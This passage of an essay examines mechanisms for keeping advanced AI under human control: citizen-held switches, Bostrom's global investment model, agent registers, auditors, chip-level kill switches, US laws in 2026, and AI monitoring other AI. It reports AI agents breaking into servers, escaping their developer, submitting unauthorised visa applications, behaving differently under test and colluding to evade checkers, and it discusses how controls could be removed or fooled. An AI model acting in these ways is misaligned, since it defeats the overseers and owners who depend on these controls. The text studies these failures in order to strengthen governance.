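- **Act:** it can stop or restrain the machine itself, as well as punish its owner.
- **Motive:** it still wants to act when acting is expensive.
- **Endure:** it keeps working after its staff have left and the technology has changed.

Port inspectors do fairly well on all five. Every large merchant ship has a number that stays with the hull when the owner or flag changes. Inspectors go aboard to look for faults, and can stop an unsafe ship from sailing. They have a reason to, because a leaking tanker would pollute their own country's coast. European maritime authorities have inspected ships under a joint agreement since 1982, and their staff has completely changed in that time. The comparison is limited, though, because a ship can't copy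 itself, notice an inspector or help write the safety rules.

### From charity to switches in citizens' hands

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the income from AGI by how much control each would give people over the capital that earns it, rather than by how much money people would get, as economists usually do.

| Arrangement | What citizens could do | Whom they would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
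| Philanthropy | Accept what the owners give | The owners |
| Basic income | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies | The state, and companies that might leave |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Also have the state vote as a shareholder, wherever a company moves | The state |
| Grants of capital | Vote their own shares and collect their own dividends | Company managers and courts |
| Grants of capital with switches | Direct, shut down or destroy particular machines | Whoever makes and maintains the switches |

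Philanthropy could in theory last forever, if robot owners refused to cooperate with any owner who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it. A basic income is a regular cash payment from the state, so its recipients influence the machines only by voting in elections. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that the state owns, like Norway's. The fund gives the state a shareholder's votes in addition to its power to make laws. Grants of capital give shares directly to citizens, so the state doesn't have to pass on the dividends.

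A fund might still control companies better than citizens could as small shareholders. Millions of small shareholders have the problem Means described in American companies, where no single shareholder has enough votes to replace the managers. A fund that voted one large block could replace them, as long as citizens could replace the politicians who ran the fund.

Governments could instead give people cash and let them buy as much control as they wanted, but Trammell and Ho suggest that many would buy too little because they are used to living on their wages. Widespread ownership might also protect people other than the owners, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership protected everyone from oppression. A state could also probably fit switches to machines more cheaply than millions of small shareholders could.

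The switches are meant to do what strikes once did, which is give governments and companies a reason to listen to people, even those whose work they no longer need. In the country where machines produce 80 of every 100 units of annual output, a month-long general strike would reduce that output by less than two units. If citizens also switched off the machines, it would fall by more than eight.

Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal might sound cartoonish and that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done wrong. A thief who stole enough codes could hold a country's hospitals to ransom. Poor citizens might sell their switches, and a persuasive AI system might talk people into giving them up. A designer could limit the damage by letting each switch stop only a tiny share of the machines, but then citizens would have to act together in large numbers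 to exert pressure. Citizens who lived on what the machines produced would also struggle, as a government would, to make a credible threat to stop them.

Switches also protect people only if new machines have them. If the number of machines doubled every year and the new ones had no switches, citizens could stop only about 3% of all machines after five years. The proposal gives people the power to act and a personal motive to use it, but it doesn't help them detect a breach, so most of them wouldn't know when to press the switch.

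### A company that anyone in the world could own

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the company or companies that develop AGI. In one version, a single American company leads, and no foreign country may own more than a set share, such as 20%. Shares could carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and those with more votes could be restricted to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it.

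The proposal relies on politicians and rich people in many countries owning shares, because they would then lose money if the host government seized the company and would have a reason to oppose the seizure. Rival countries would also have slightly less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Bostrom prefers to build on property law because people already understand and rely on it, whereas a new international agency could take years to set up.

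Bostrom also argues that this would be less unequal than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Ownership of shares worldwide has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. But these figures measure ownership, and votes can be far more concentrated, as with Anthropic's single Class F share.

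A more serious objection is that shareholders couldn't steer such a company while AI was changing quickly. Shareholders usually vote once a year. If AI researchers made a year's worth of today's progress every month, twelve years' worth would pass between votes. Shareholders would also know much less than the managers, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning they would mostly approve what the managers proposed.

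Bostrom similarly argues that regulators would take too long to draft rules in a fast-moving situation, which he compares to a military campaign that depends on commanders in the field. The faster things moved, the more would depend on the values and competence of whoever held the key positions. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or placing officials inside the company, as the American government already does at defence contractors. That might work, but it would give control to the officials and managers involved, and shareholders would keep only their dividends.

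It would also weaken one of the model's main attractions. Bostrom sees value in a dual veto, because a risky project could go ahead only if both the company and the host government wanted it, whereas a state project needs only the government's support. But officials who worked closely with managers every day might come to share their views, and if the two sides always agreed, the second veto would add little protection.

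Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence and expects that more fundamental reforms may be necessary afterwards, so he does not strongly claim that it would last. A company that became the richest in history might also be able to block any reform that threatened its owners.

### Knowing which machine did it

A shareholder or regulator can't act against a machine without knowing which one it is. A public register, like the one Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps, would help most with identifying it. The technology needed is ordinary, since browsers already check websites' digital certificates billions of times a day. A shop could check an AI agent's certificate without learning the owner's name, just as it can accept a card without seeing the customer's bank records. Investigators could still find the owner if something went wrong.

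Arbel and colleagues would make joining such a register compulsory for AI agents that do business with the public, and would make businesses check agents' certificates. A business that didn't check might have to share liability for the harm an agent caused. A milder version would apply only to risky sectors such as finance and health care. Honest businesses might register voluntarily, because banks and customers would want to know whom they could sue, but Arbel and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. A pedestrian can't check a driverless car's certificate before the car hits them, an agent may present a false certificate, and a money launderer would rather deal with an agent that has none.

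A compulsory register would give the authorities some power to act, since an agent whose registration they cancelled could not buy computing power from honest companies. Arbel and colleagues compare a model's weights without resources to DNA in a test tube. But a register would be much less useful against agents that can steal computing power by breaking into servers, and OpenAI agents have already broken into Hugging Face's.

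The register also wouldn't necessarily show which software was using a certificate. An agent could lend its digital key to a different model, and the register would still show the original owner. That record is enough for a court seeking damages, but it wouldn't let an engineer find every copy of a faulty model.

### Auditors and who pays them

Audits can detect breaches that a company would prefer not to report. An outside auditor might read a developer's logs, test its models and check whether staff follow its safety rules. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor risks losing a customer by finding fault. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron's accounts were badly misleading, and it went bankrupt the following year.

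An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were really higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

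Auditors of AI could work under the same rules. But AI models are harder to measure than a factory's smoke, because they often recognise tests and may behave differently during them. An annual audit may also describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Better pay arrangements would therefore motivate auditors to report honestly, but their reports could still be wrong or out of date.

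### Switches in chips and data centres

Governments could try to control the hardware that AI models run on, since a model can't do anything without it. For example, a chip could require a new digital permit every month and stop working when the permit expired. A regulator could then stop a model without its owner's help by withholding permits, although it would need a way to tell which chips were running that model.

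Bostrom describes a version in which several countries share the power to stop data centres. Each country regularly sends a message signed with its own secret key. Suppose there are nine countries and the data centres need at least four messages to keep running. Any six countries could stop them by staying silent, because only three messages would then arrive. But any four countries could keep them running over the objections of the other five.

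He suggests this mainly to protect foreign investors if the American government tried to seize the company. The countries could also withhold their messages if the AI became dangerous. But they would first have to find out about the danger, and a country whose economy depended on the AI might send its message anyway. The host government would also possess the data centres, so its engineers might eventually be able to remove the check.

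Hardware controls are quite a good way to act against a machine, and they could spread quickly because data centres need new chips within several years. They would have to keep spreading, since a single large manufacturer that sold chips without them could make the system useless within a few years. In September 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

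### What American law requires at the end of 2026

Three American states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models, and these laws rely mostly on disclosure. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, generally gives them 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. Illinois goes further on detection by being the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July.

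New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer with revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

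New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. That is fast for a regulator, but OpenAI's escaped agent in September was online for only about two and a half hours after the alert. The escape might not have counted as a loss of control under the law, because according to Bot Mutiny that category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the regulator is doing its job. Other regulators might be able to, because *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

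Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for computing, $1 million buys about 35 minutes. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

New York has at least assigned specific people to enforcement. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Both are very small compared with the companies they will oversee.

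The federal government has no comparable law and relies on the White House accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on 29 September that the accord raised questions about enforcement. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates in early December, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

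These pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything. But the government does pay some attention to incidents. Its AI task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then told developers to report such behaviour (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

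| | Identify | Detect | Act | Motive | Endure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers, not individual machines | Company reports and whistleblowers | Through the company only | Public officials | A statute, until legislators change it |
| New York's RAISE Act | A register of large developers, not machines | Company reports within 72 hours | Through the company only | Public officials, including a dedicated unit | A statute, but with a fixed computing threshold |
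| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers, not individual machines | Annual outside audits from 2028 | Through the company only | Public officials, and auditors if they are independent | A statute, until legislators change it |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal teams and outside auditors | Through the company only | The companies' own interest and political pressure | Weak, since anyone can drop a voluntary pledge |

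None of the four can act directly against a machine, because each works through the company that owns it. This is reasonable as long as the company can stop its own models, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. If a model escaped from its developer, a fine would punish the developer and leave the model running.

A law based on a computing threshold can stay in force after it has stopped working. Suppose developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power needed the year before. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^24 three years later, far below New York's threshold. Because a law's rules are fixed in advance, its makers' mistakes remain until someone corrects them, as do mistakes in the goals given to a distant colony's machines.

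### When the enforcers rely on machines

Legislators and regulators would probably need AI to keep such rules up to date. An office with a handful of employees can't read every log from millions of agents, so it would use AI to read them. A court might then use AI to judge the regulator's evidence, and a legislature might use it to rewrite the law. The people in charge of each institution would then rely on agents that know more than they do, which is the same problem they were supposed to help owners with.

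In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI systems will play several roles in the law at once. They will be subject to it in practice, because their actions will either comply with it or break it. They will use it, for instance by making contracts. They will also increasingly write, interpret and enforce it. Some of this is already happening. A city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some American federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

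A system that helped to write the rules for its own behaviour could make them lenient. In Kolt's example, an AI system weakens the regulation of cryptocurrency so that it can trade more freely. Anthropic has already invited several Claude models to help write the document that guides Claude's behaviour, and in many cases they supplied the first draft of a passage. This is only a small step, because people at Anthropic could still reject what the models wrote, but their control over the result depends on how well they can judge the drafts.

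Law written by machines might also be hard for people to follow, because new rules could appear faster than anyone could learn them or rest on reasoning that people couldn't understand. Kolt warns of "legal disempowerment", the gradual loss of people's influence over the legal system. Owners would then have valid titles under a law they couldn't change or fully understand.

Better enforcement could be dangerous for owners too. At present, officials miss many minor offences, and Kolt thinks this leaves people room to practise civil disobedience and challenge bad laws. AI systems that caught every breach would give enormous power to whoever directed them. A government that used them to protect owners' property from thieves could also use them to confiscate all of that property very quickly.

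Punishing the machines themselves might not work. Kolt doubts that developers will want to build in penalties that cost them money, that people could always disable an AI system more capable than they are, and that the threat of punishment would deter a system with unfamiliar motives. An alternative is to design AI systems that treat the law as binding in itself, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought people do in a healthy legal system. Such a system might respect a law's purpose instead of searching for loopholes, but it would be hard to tell apart from one that obeyed only when it expected to be tested.

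### Machines that check other machines

The best reply to the regress is that no enforcer needs to be trustworthy by itself. Courts, legislatures and the police are all run by fallible people, and each restrains the others. AI systems from rival developers could also restrain one another, and their owners would have a motive to let them, because a company gains customers by exposing a competitor's faults. Kolt considers using advanced AI systems to check whether other systems obey the law, and notes that developers have for several years used models to test other models.

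How much this helps depends on how different the checkers are. Suppose three AI systems examine everything another system does, and each misses 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of breaches. But if half of each system's misses come from a flaw they share, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many. Kolt expects most AI systems in the law to be built on a handful of models, and calls the resulting uniformity of values and errors a "legal monoculture". An extreme case would be a regulator that rented its checker from the company it regulates.

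Systems with different flaws could still agree to cover for one another if they gained more by doing so than by exposing each other. Separate institutions make such an agreement harder to keep, because each has its own staff, computers and information. The opposite rulings on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk were inconvenient, but they meant that neither the Defense Department nor a single judge could settle the matter alone.

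People could keep a useful role in this arrangement without understanding everything the machines do, by requiring a machine to stop whenever any checker objected and then taking time to find out who was right. If each of three checkers wrongly objected to 2% of harmless actions, the machine would stop unnecessarily for about 6% of those actions. A research laboratory might accept that, but a hospital or a power grid could accept it only if a backup could take over during each stop.
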